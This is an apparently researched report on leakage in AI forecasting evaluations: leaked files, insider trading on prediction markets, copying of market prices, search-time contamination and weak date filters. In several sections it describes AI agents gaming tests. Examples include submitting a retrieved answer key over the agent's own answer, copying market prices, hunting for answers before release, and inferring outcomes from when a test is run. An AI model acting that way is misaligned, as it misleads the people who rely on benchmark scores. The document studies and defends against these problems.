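Neither inquiry found evidence of hacking or of a deliberate leak by staff. The OBR's website used an add-on that can hide a file's real address until a set time. Someone had switched on an option that lets readers open documents in their browser, which exposed the real address, and the server did not block access to it. The address was also easy to predict, and BBC journalists were among those who guessed it. The previous autumn's file name ended in "Oct_2024" and the new one in "November_2025" (BBC, 2025).

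At least one person had prepared for this by requesting the file before it existed. The requests began at 15:22 the day before, and 520 of the 534 made before the upload carried the same unusual browser signature. For hours, these arrived every 60 to 90 seconds, and the NCSC concluded that a program had very probably sent them. The first successful download came from an internet address that had sent some of those requests.

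The first inquiry counted 43 downloads before the developer renamed the file, but it did not have the logs of the delivery service that stores copies of the website's files. With those logs, the NCSC counted at least 24,701 downloads. Some came after the renaming, because the stored copies were still available. The NCSC also found 16 early downloads of the OBR's previous forecast, in March 2025, where the first inquiry had found one. No logs survive for earlier forecasts, so the NCSC could not rule out that people had read those early too. An absence of reported leaks is therefore weak evidence that an office has kept its figures secret.

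A question about the size of the tax rises might reasonably have closed when the Chancellor stood up to speak, which would have left it open for 53 minutes after the Reuters alert. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, lost his job over the affair, and the NCSC recommended publishing market-sensitive documents on the government's main website, GOV.UK, which has built-in scheduling. The OBR has since adopted interim arrangements that use both GOV.UK and its own site, according to its *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026).

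### Who may trade on a secret

Market operators deal with insiders mainly by restricting who can trade. Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates, forbids trading by people with inside information or influence over the outcome. Its staff compare traders' names with lists of people connected to an event, such as salaried campaign workers, and search social media and employment records. According to *'Survival is at stake'* (Bruggeman, Katersky and Simpson, 2026), the company opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. It checked the *Survivor* contestants and found none among its traders.

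On February 25, 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory describing the YouTube editor's case and that of a candidate for governor of California who had bet on their own candidacy. According to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), a trade may be illegal or break an exchange's rules if the trader can influence the outcome, or if the trader uses confidential information in breach of an existing duty of trust, such as an employee's duty to an employer.

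Much informed trading falls outside these rules. Katten explains that the CFTC has traditionally let derivatives traders use non-public information they obtained lawfully, whereas US securities law is stricter. A fan who reads a spoiler on Reddit has no duty of confidentiality to CBS, unlike the editor, who owed one to the channel. Someone who found a budget forecast by typing a guessable address seems to be in a similar position to the fan, though lawyers could dispute that.

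More serious cases have reached the courts. The CFTC's first insider-trading complaint over event contracts was against a US soldier who allegedly used classified information to bet on a military operation, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*. The soldier pleaded not guilty in a parallel criminal case. In May 2026 prosecutors charged a Google employee with making more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on what people were searching for on Google. The alleged bets resemble trading on an embargoed statistic, because Google had the search figures before the public did.

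Enforcement usually comes after the trade, when the price may already have moved. Even if a ban stopped every insider from betting, thousands of other people could still trade on a rumour that an insider started. The question stays open and its price stays public, so an AI system that copies the price also benefits from whatever those traders know.

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, said in 2025 that the site gives people a "financial incentive" to "divulge the information to the market", and presented this as an advantage (quoted by Bruggeman and colleagues). The company now stresses surveillance, and says it has referred nearly 100 suspected cases of insider trading to US law enforcement. But preventing insider trading conflicts with drawing out information, since a price becomes more accurate when people who know the answer trade.

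### Whether such markets should exist

Critics want to remove these questions altogether instead of just excluding insiders. Dustin Gouker, a consultant who writes about the industry, told Axios that markets on results somebody already knows are "some of the silliest things that exist in the space". Gouker thinks reality-show markets do not help anyone insure against a loss or discover a useful price. Raskin argues that they take money from people who don't know the answer, spoil programmes for viewers and earn fees for the exchange, none of which is a good reason for the CFTC to allow them.

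A bill from Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar would ban contracts where "someone knows the outcome in advance" or completely controls it. According to Bruggeman and colleagues, this would affect a large share of what Kalshi and Polymarket offer. Sean Patrick Maloney, who leads a trade group for regulated exchanges, replies that insider trading is already illegal and that the existing bans need "real teeth". He also says that lawmakers who attack the industry are acting for casino lobbyists. Kalshi defends its *Survivor* market by arguing that people who trade on public rumours take a risk, because the rumours may be wrong.

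That defence is fair to the traders, who had read a forum post but had not seen the votes. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to use the price as a forecast, because a price based on a reliable spoiler measures how much traders trust the spoiler and shows little about whether they could have picked the winner before filming began.

Congress has not acted on the objection. By late August 2026, members had introduced at least 21 bills on prediction markets, and none had left committee, according to K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026). The Senate did ban its own members and staff from trading on these markets in April.

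The CFTC has meanwhile made it easier to offer event contracts. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, the commission approved a final rule on which contracts it may prohibit as contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. Under the rule, the commission first checks whether a contract's outcome depends on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct. If it does, the commission can review the contract, but the contract is not automatically banned. The five categories do not include contracts whose outcome somebody already knows.

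The June 2026 draft of this rule listed information leakage and the exploitation of non-public information among the factors in a review. But those factors counted only if a contract fell into one of the categories, and the draft placed awards outside "gaming", so a market on the Peace Prize would not have been reviewed. A season of *Survivor* is harder to classify, because its players compete in games of skill but a jury's vote decides the winner. The draft also let exchanges start trading before a review was complete and gave the commission 90 days to finish one, by which time many prize markets would be over.

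Other new rules focus on who is trading. According to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026), the CFTC adopted a reporting rule in November that requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with reporting due to start on January 29, 2027. This should make insiders easier to trace. Studios are also issuing guidelines against betting on casting news, release dates and studio earnings, according to The A.V. Club's *Hollywood cracking down on industry insiders betting on Kalshi, Polymarket* (2026). Kalshi and Polymarket were still promoting contracts on reality television in October, according to MarketWatch's *Kalshi is coming for 'Dancing with the Stars' fans* (2026).

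Exchanges could also stop trading when the outcome becomes fixed, as Kalshi does on the last day of the quarter for Tesla's deliveries. This would have worked for the Peace Prize only if the exchange had known which day the committee would decide. It would have ruled out Kalshi's *Survivor* 50 market entirely, because trading opened about seven months after filming ended.

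## How search agents find answers on the live web

A leaked answer changes an AI system's score only if the system finds it before the question closes. Forecasting agents typically read the resolution criteria, open the source that will settle the question, search the news, perhaps check market prices, and then give a probability. They can come across the answer at nearly every step.

| Step | What the agent wants | How it can get the answer instead |
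|---|---|---|
| Reading the criteria | What counts as Yes, and who decides | The criteria name the page where the outcome will appear |
| Opening the named source | The latest value and its history | The source already shows the final figure |
| Searching news and documents | Recent events and expert opinion | A spoiler, a file that somebody put online by mistake, or component figures that fix the total |
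| Checking market prices | What other forecasters think | Traders who know the outcome have already moved the price |
| Writing the forecast | A probability that fits the evidence | The agent copies a result or a price |

### From the criteria to the source

An agent can usually learn where to look from a question's resolution criteria. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, repeating the searches every two days. Each time, a language model wrote up to four initial queries, one of which was meant to find the rule and the source that would settle the question.

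GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, takes screenshots of the pages at a question's resolution links. Metaculus also advises bot makers to add web scraping, the automatic extraction of data from web pages. Supporting that advice, one maker quoted in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, a collection of 37 survey responses from the same contest, blamed many of a bot's mistakes on not having "the latest specific relevant value".

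Checking for the latest value can also turn up the answer. Tao and colleagues recorded a question about whether a new release would get a Metascore, an average of critics' reviews, above 90. Scores above 90 appeared online the day after the release. All the models they tested raised their forecasts sharply, while the market price stayed below 50%. The models were right, but they had simply read the scores before traders reacted to them.

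### Components, spoilers and old news

Sometimes no page states the outcome, and a model has to infer it from published figures that come close to fixing it. Another of these questions asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a certain week. The canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer could be Yes only if the canal ran at its limit all week. The market probability was 6%. All the models had retrieved the limits, but three made poor inferences from them and put the probability between 43% and 60%.

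An agent needs less reasoning to get an answer from a spoiler or a misplaced file. The Reddit post that named the *Survivor* winner was public for months, and Google had indexed the statement on AI risk before its release. Whether an agent finds such a page depends partly on its search service. Tao and colleagues found that about four in five of the links they collected were each returned by only one of the four services, so bots using one service may find a leaked page that bots using the others never see.

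Agents also find answers to the wrong question. While forecasting an American football game in the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of the coming game. The other three models read the same pages correctly. A bot maker in the survey lost 90 points by not telling the bot that, by Metaculus's convention, it should assume the event has not happened yet, and another maker's worst result had a similar cause. Metaculus's standard prompt includes a line that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied", which protects against this error.

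### How often live searches find an answer

Tao and colleagues recorded the search results that one service returned for 60 questions while the questions were still open. After the questions had settled, a language model that knew the outcomes read the results and flagged 3% of them. For 10% of the questions, the flagged results nearly stated the outcome. These findings are a partial check on the common view, stated in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), that live benchmarks "cannot leak outcomes".

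Only six questions were flagged, and some of the flags were mistakes, such as one based on an article about an earlier game. Most of the others concerned results that were already public, such as a review score above the threshold. With a sample of 60, the true flagging rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The way the researchers selected questions probably lowered the rate. They dropped markets priced below 10% or above 90% and stopped collecting before each event began, which would have excluded most questions whose answers were already widely known.

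No comparable figure exists for a live tournament. None of the 37 bot makers in the survey reported that a bot had found the answer to a live question, though one warned that search reveals the answers in tests on past questions. This is weak evidence that bots don't find live answers, because prizewinners have little reason to report such finds and the bots run without human involvement, so a maker may never notice one.

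A comparison of search tools gives indirect evidence of how often bots find answers. In the spring contest, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. The bot using AskNews averaged 3.23 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 6.76, which overlapped with that of a bot that did no research. If the questions were toss-ups, finding the answers to a fifth of them would have added almost 14 points per question, an obvious difference. Finding one in twenty would have added about 3.4 points, which might be indistinguishable from random variation. So AskNews summaries did not routinely supply answers, but they could have done so occasionally, and agents that open more pages might find more. No one has measured how often bots look up answers in live tournaments.

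The risk is much clearer once a deadline has passed, because agents can then search for the actual outcomes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) excluded three systems from its ForecastBench results because they would have made their forecasts after the deadline.

### Copying a price

An agent can learn a prediction market's price from search results without visiting the market. Tao and colleagues removed every search result that showed the question's own market price, which was 6.5% of all results. Some bots look for prices on purpose. One bot maker in the survey named checking prediction markets as one of the two most useful additions to a bot.

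A market price can reflect information that the agent cannot find on any page. In the recordings, all four search services returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies for one album. The market price implied a 99% chance that it would sell more than 50,000, and it sold 61,000. The traders had presumably followed sales data that search engines do not index. An agent that copied the price would have been right without knowing why, and would have done equally well if the traders had been insiders.

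ForecastBench gives its forecasters a price. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the prompt includes the market's probability from ten days before the forecasts are due. The scoring uses a newer price, from the due date itself. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what this means for the scores from the benchmark's published code and 423,396 resolved forecasts. For each market question, let p be the forecast, m the market price on the due date and y the outcome (1 or 0). Then

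adjusted score = average of [(p − y)² − (m − y)²]

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. C is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 on August 11, 2026. Someone who submitted the due-date price every time would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of about 72.3. Submitting the older price from the prompt would give an index of 70.9, because that price was less accurate. The table compares these two values with forecasters' results on market questions.

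| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Anyone copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models did much better when they could see the market price, but they would have done better still by submitting that price unchanged. Doing so would have scored 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored at or below that.

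Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually. 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median both did significantly better. About 90 forecasters had results consistent with no real difference from the market, and chance alone would make about two of them look significantly better. But others had already drawn attention to Cassi and the superforecasters before this analysis, so luck is a less convincing explanation for their results than it would be for two forecasters picked from the list afterwards.

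The adjusted score in Dominus uses the due-date price, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt and had a Brier score that was better by about 0.008. This made the test harder than Dominus implies when it describes the result as a failure to beat the price the forecasters were shown. A few more forecasters might have beaten that older price.

### The parity dispute

In April 2026, Good Judgment wrote in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that some AI systems were "copying the answer key". It cited a finding by ForecastBench's own team that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment suspected that tournament entrants were also fetching live prices when they submitted.

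Some entries stay very close to the market price. According to Dominus, one anonymous system in the top 30 made 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of it. But half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree. Dominus also cautions that a forecast's closeness to the market price does not show how the system produced it.

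A system can use a market price without copying it. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price and let it trade, the gap between its forecasts and the price shrank by about half, and the model seldom copied the price outright. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that Cassi's system had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these a better test of human-like skill than questions drawn from data series, because they often need judgement about one-off events. It found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), and cautioned that its results fitted parity better than outperformance. Good Judgment replied that the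 announcement ignored the copying problem. It cited a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on interest-rate decisions and, in explaining one forecast, wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

The institute's scoring partly addresses this complaint. The institute told Dominus that tournament systems have tools, so they should be measured against the market price on the due date. A system that only looks up that price can therefore do no better than tie with the market. Cassi's index is more than four points above what such a system would get, so copying alone does not explain its position.

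Copying market prices could still affect the comparison with the superforecasters. Cassi leads them by one point, and a forecaster that only copied the price would gain 1.3 points by using the due-date price instead of the one in the prompt. The superforecasters had seen prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The leaderboard therefore compares how much each forecaster adds to a price, and the order of the top two could depend on who had the more recent price. In this sense the parity claim is reasonable, but it doesn't show that either would do as well on a question with no market.

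Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. It fell because C rose as harder questions resolved. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Answer keys found during a test

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measures more directly what agents do when they find an answer, using tests whose answers are already online. The paper uses the term search-time contamination for cases where an agent's search returns clues derived from the test itself. The researchers ran three Perplexity search agents on three well-known tests and checked the logs for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

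On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of them. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Because few questions were affected, the effect on the whole exam was at most about half a percentage point. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, so the rates depend heavily on the search tool.

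An agent blocked from one site can still find answers on others. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for answers to six sets of medical questions anywhere on the web. Their main test agent, Tongyi Deep Research, could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, but only about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. They estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%.

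They distinguish between links that merely look like copies of the test, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both question and answer. Only pages with the answer helped consistently. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answers were right 19% of the time when it retrieved such a page and 79% of the time one step later. (The 19% is somewhat too low, because the researchers counted steps without a provisional answer as wrong.)

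A search agent can find many answers without raising its score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It got 97% right without search, which left little room to improve, and 99% with it. As in forecasting, looking up answers helps most on questions the system would otherwise get wrong.

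Restricting an agent to reputable sources does not reliably prevent leakage either. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the 100 MedQA answers. But on a test built from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues found a leakage rate of 78%.

These rates do not apply to live forecasting, because exam answers stay online for years, often beside the exact wording of the question, while the answer to a live question is usually not on the web until publication. But an agent that finds the answer to a live question will probably use it in the same way. Blocking pages is also harder for a forecasting organiser, because the page that will settle a question often has the best evidence on it, whereas an agent has little need for Hugging Face to answer a medical question honestly.

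### Research, luck and answer-hunting

An agent that opens a statistics office's website to get last month's inflation rate is doing legitimate research. If the office has mistakenly posted the new rate a day early, the agent finds the answer by luck. An agent that searches for leaked copies of the release, or guesses its web address as somebody did with the British budget forecast, is trying to get the answer before its release. An agent with enough access might also go beyond public pages, which is more a security problem than a search problem.

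An agent can't tell research from luck until the page loads. To tell them apart afterwards, an organiser needs to know what the page showed when the agent loaded it. Hunting differs in its purpose, and the best evidence of purpose is the queries the agent wrote and the addresses it tried.

An organiser normally sees little of a bot's searching. It receives each forecast and knows when it arrived. Metaculus also requires bots to post a comment explaining their reasoning, and their makers must let its staff inspect the code. The comment may not mention that the bot found the result. The code can show that a bot opens resolution links, but not what the linked pages said at the time. If a language model writes the queries, it can search for the result even if nothing in the code tells it to. Commercial research services make inspection harder because, according to Wang and colleagues, they return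 a summary and a list of web addresses but not the full search record.

With complete logs and saved pages, an organiser could establish fairly well which answers an agent saw, but often not whether it had been looking for them. On MedXpertQA, links that looked like copies of the test turned up for about 41% of the questions, while the agent retrieved an answer for only about 1%. Wang and colleagues treat such links as a sign that the agent was looking for the test, but a search engine can also return them for a query that wasn't meant to find it.

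## How tests on past questions give the answer away

In pastcasting, the answers are already public, often on hundreds of pages, but researchers get their scores at once and can use large samples. For example, *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets that had already settled. Each model forecast each market as of five dates, with and without web search, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. Some of the markets had stayed open for eleven months, so running the same test live would have taken about that long.

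Testers usually choose questions that resolved after a model's training cutoff, so that it can't remember the outcomes. Answers can also leak in two other ways that are harder to prevent. The search tool may return information from after the forecast date, which is the past date the system has to forecast from. The way the tester picked the questions may also reveal how they turned out.

### What gets past a date filter

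Many testers, including Lee and colleagues, rely on date filters that tell a search engine to return only pages from before a given day. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, 393 for Google and 389 for DuckDuckGo. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question, and the researchers set the filter to the day the question opened. About a third of the more than 73,000 pages they collected contained information from after that day.

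Much of this later information was harmless. To see how much would help a forecaster, the researchers gave each page, with the question and its known answer, to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which graded the page from 0 to 4. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each grade.

| Grade | Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
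| 1 or more | On the topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | A major clue, or part of the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people also graded 134 pages by hand. The model's grade matched theirs 76% of the time, counting grades 0 and 1 as the same, and most of its errors were between neighbouring grades.

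A forecasting agent rarely reads a hundred pages, so it would find fewer answers than the table suggests. Among the questions that the researchers used in a later experiment, those with at least one grade-4 page on Google had an average of 2.6 such pages. If the other questions are similar, an agent that opened ten pages at random would find the answer to roughly one question in ten. Real agents open the pages that look most relevant, which may also be the most likely to contain the answer.

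That later experiment measured the effect on scores, again with gpt-oss-120b as the forecaster. The 93 yes-or-no questions all opened in 2025, after the model's training cutoff, and Google had returned at least one grade-4 page for each. Without any pages, the model had a Brier score of 0.244, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With pages free of later information, about 74 per question, it scored 0.242. With only the pages graded 3 or 4, about five per question, it scored 0.108, which the paper's abstract gives as 0.10. That difference is more than thirteen times what FutureSearch calls a substantial gap between systems.

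The model did not score perfectly even with pages that contained the answer. It scored 0.129 with grade-4 pages alone. El Lahib and colleagues think the additional grade-3 pages helped by corroborating the answer. The median score was 0.014, which corresponds to giving the true outcome a probability of about 88%, so a minority of bad misses must account for most of the average.

The inflation in a typical published score is probably much smaller. Every question in this experiment had a page with the answer, and the model saw the leaky pages without any clean ones. It also gained nothing from 74 clean pages, so it was a weak forecaster with a lot of room to improve. The result is also uncertain because the same model was both grader and forecaster, and it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

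Leaks were more common for questions with older forecast dates, probably because older pages have had more time to be updated. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained information from after the forecast date, compared with 35% for 2023 and 27% for 2025. The decline was almost the same on DuckDuckGo. Using recent questions therefore reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

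### How later information gets onto old pages

Often, the publisher has updated the page since it first appeared. One question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but its publisher had kept adding launches through 2023. Some pages update automatically. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, describes a search about the company Tapestry with a date limit of July 21, 2024. The search tool returned the share price from July 2025, taken from a live price display on the page.

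Boxes of related articles cause the same problem on pages whose main text never changes. For the missile question, the search also returned a 2016 article whose text mentioned nothing later, but beside it was a link to a story about a launch in December 2023.

Sometimes a page gives the answer away by leaving something out. Another question, from October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war, so a reader could infer that none had happened. El Lahib and colleagues never graded an omission above 3, because even a thorough page can be incomplete.

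Finally, the date on a page may be wrong. For a question from November 2021 about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023. A tester who also checked the date on the page would have accepted it. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 14, 2024, that reported Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used 17.4 million news articles that a web crawler collected in 2024 and 2025, but their declared dates ran from 1995 to 2029. The study therefore dated each article by when the crawler collected it.

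Statistics can give away the answer even when every date is right, because agencies revise them. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, a Google system called ERA forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states and territories for the 2024/25 season, after the season had ended. Its forecast error was 11% lower than that of the combined forecast run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) traced virtually all of this advantage to ERA's use of corrected figures that weren't available when the CDC's forecasters made their predictions.

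The two were equally accurate where revisions had changed the latest figure by 1% or less, but ERA's error was 31% lower where revisions had changed it by more than a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of place and week accounted for a fifth of ERA's advantage. ERA started from more accurate figures than anyone had at the time, although it did not see the admissions it had to forecast. A revised version of ERA later came first in a live test, so the system may well have been good, but the pastcast was poor evidence of that.

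### Rankings shaped by later events

Even if a tester removes every page written or changed after the forecast date, the search engine still ranks the remaining pages using today's software and information about what turned out to matter.

Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only later. A search for "jan 6", limited to before 2020, returned an article on how the Electoral College works, although the date became strongly linked to American elections only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "Yamal", limited to the first half of 2022, returned a fan-forum discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer, among the top five results.

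Search results can hint at the answer even if every page is old and unaltered, because an article that warned of something that later happened may now rank above ten that dismissed the idea. Someone searching before the event would have seen a different balance of opinion.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Paleka and colleagues present some of their examples as strong hypotheses, since nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018. As a check, they searched for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, and got mostly neutral results that didn't include the battle. But a handful of searches can't show how much ranking changes forecasts.

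A more controlled experiment supports the mechanism. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers, which are models that score how well a passage matches a query. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. One sentence contained the answer that the retriever's underlying model rated more likely, and the other contained an alternative. The larger the gap between those ratings, the more the retriever tended to score the sentence with the likelier answer above the other, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. Some of this preference remained even when the sentence with the likelier answer was about a different relationship from the one in the query.

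The experiment used established facts and artificial sentences, not forecasting questions. But if a retriever has learned who won an election, the same bias would make it rank old articles naming the winner higher. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older retriever, or a simple word-matching method that contains no knowledge of events. Either would reduce leakage but probably find worse evidence.

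### When only one answer could have been graded

In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A pastcast run in 2025 might include this question, because she died in 2022 and the answer is known to be No. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so only her death could have settled the question by 2025. A forecaster that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health.

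The same reasoning in symbols, where T is the date of the test, is

P(Yes | graded by T) = P(Yes and graded by T) / P(graded by T) = 0

The numerator is zero because a Yes could not be graded before 2026. A forecaster who gave her a 30% chance in 2021 would have had a Brier score of 0.09 on this question. Someone who used the date of the test to infer that the answer was No would have scored zero, the best possible Brier score.

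The deduction works in the other direction for questions about whether something will happen before a distant deadline. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, from a set that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. All the questions in that set had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and this one could have resolved that early only if the answer was Yes. At least 3.8% of the set had resolved early in this way. Every question in another set, PROPHET, had resolved by August 2024, and at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that.

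Exploiting this on 10% of questions would improve an average Brier score of 0.12 by about 0.012, as much as looking up the answers to those questions. To do so, the system would have to detect that it is being tested and estimate the date of the test. Telling it that today is a past date makes that harder, although a system tuned on such questions could learn the pattern without explicit reasoning. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that these flaws inflated any published result.

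Their remedy is to use a question only if every possible outcome could have been confirmed by the date of the test. Metaculus resolved the NATO question as Yes in April 2023, when Finland joined, but nobody could have confirmed a No until the start of 2024. Someone assembling a test in the summer of 2023 should therefore have left the question out, but could safely include it in 2025. The rule excludes many long-range questions, which are already scarce.

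### Questions written from the news

Testers who run short of questions can have a language model write new ones from recent news articles. The model reads a report about an event from last month and writes a question that someone could supposedly have asked the month before.

News reports mostly cover things that happened, so the answers to questions written from them lean towards Yes. The questions also contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One, from a set that Dai and colleagues published in 2025, asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Any sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero before the event, but one that knows the question came from a news report would say Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in the set are this specific,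 though they admit the judgement is subjective.

They also tested how well a system could do using only such clues. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and had it answer the later ones without any search. It could not have known anything about the events, but it got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it got up to 80% right, compared with 25% for guessing. It got only 55% right on questions that people had written for Metaculus and 59% on those written for Manifold. Rewriting the multiple-choice questions with a newer model and better instructions reduced its accuracy on them to 55%, still more than twice the rate for guessing.

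Other questions never get written. A company that closes in early 2025 drops out of the news, so nobody writes a question about its revenue that autumn, although a forecaster in 2024 could easily have been asked one. The test therefore contains too few such failures.

Adding a slightly altered copy of each question, worded so that the copy has the opposite answer, is a partial remedy, but Paleka and colleagues found that this still produced overly specific questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead has a model write questions whose answer is usually a name or place. This removes the advantage of answering Yes, but every question still comes from something that made the news.

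### Screening out leaky pages

The usual defence against search results that reveal the answer is to have a second model screen them before the forecaster reads them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines this with a date filter, limits on data tools and a block on links in the question that might show its outcome. Another model checked 2,272 of the search results and found 341 leaks, of which the screen had removed 320. The screen had also removed 577 clean results, about 30% of all the clean ones. The remaining leaks made up only 1.5% of the results the forecaster saw, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions on which it had searched the web. Both models made mistakes. For example, the screen rejected a page on typical summer weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025, which was after the forecast date.

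*AIA Forecaster* puts the share of leaky search results at a similar 1.65% and finds that they hardly matter. Removing every result flagged by its developers' leak detector changed the system's Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But the detector missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a hand-checked sample, so removing the flagged results would have left about a third of the leaks in place. A small live trial provides better evidence. On 64 markets that were still open when it forecast them, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, so the system's results do not seem to depend on leaks.

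The effect of leaks also depends on the model. The same system scored best with gpt-oss-120b, out of all the models its developers tried, but they called this result a "mirage". They found leaks in 17% of its news queries, affecting 57% of the questions. If the 17% counts flags that nobody checked by hand, the true share is lower, because about four in five flags in the hand-checked sample were false alarms. El Lahib and colleagues used the same model, so the large effect they measured may partly reflect how readily it uses leaked text.

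Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that date-filtered search does not always reveal the answer. Just before the markets closed, every model with search had a Brier score at least 73% worse than the market's. If the searches had usually returned the outcome, the models should have easily beaten the market.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked at how much leaked information drives a forecast, which a count of leaky pages can't show. They split a model's written reasoning into separate claims and calculated

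leakage rate = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

Here φᵢ is the average change in the prediction score from adding claim i to different combinations of the other claims, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim became public only after the forecast date and 0 otherwise. On 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models tested, the rate was below 1% without search and between 17% and 19% with date-filtered search.

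Their remedy, TimeSPEC, checks each claim, searches again to replace the leaked ones, and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass. This reduced the rate to between 3% and 4%. On a separate set of older questions, it worsened Brier scores by 0.003 to 0.015, presumably in part because it removed accuracy that had come from leaks. But TimeSPEC checks claims in much the same way as the measure does, so both will probably miss the same leaks.

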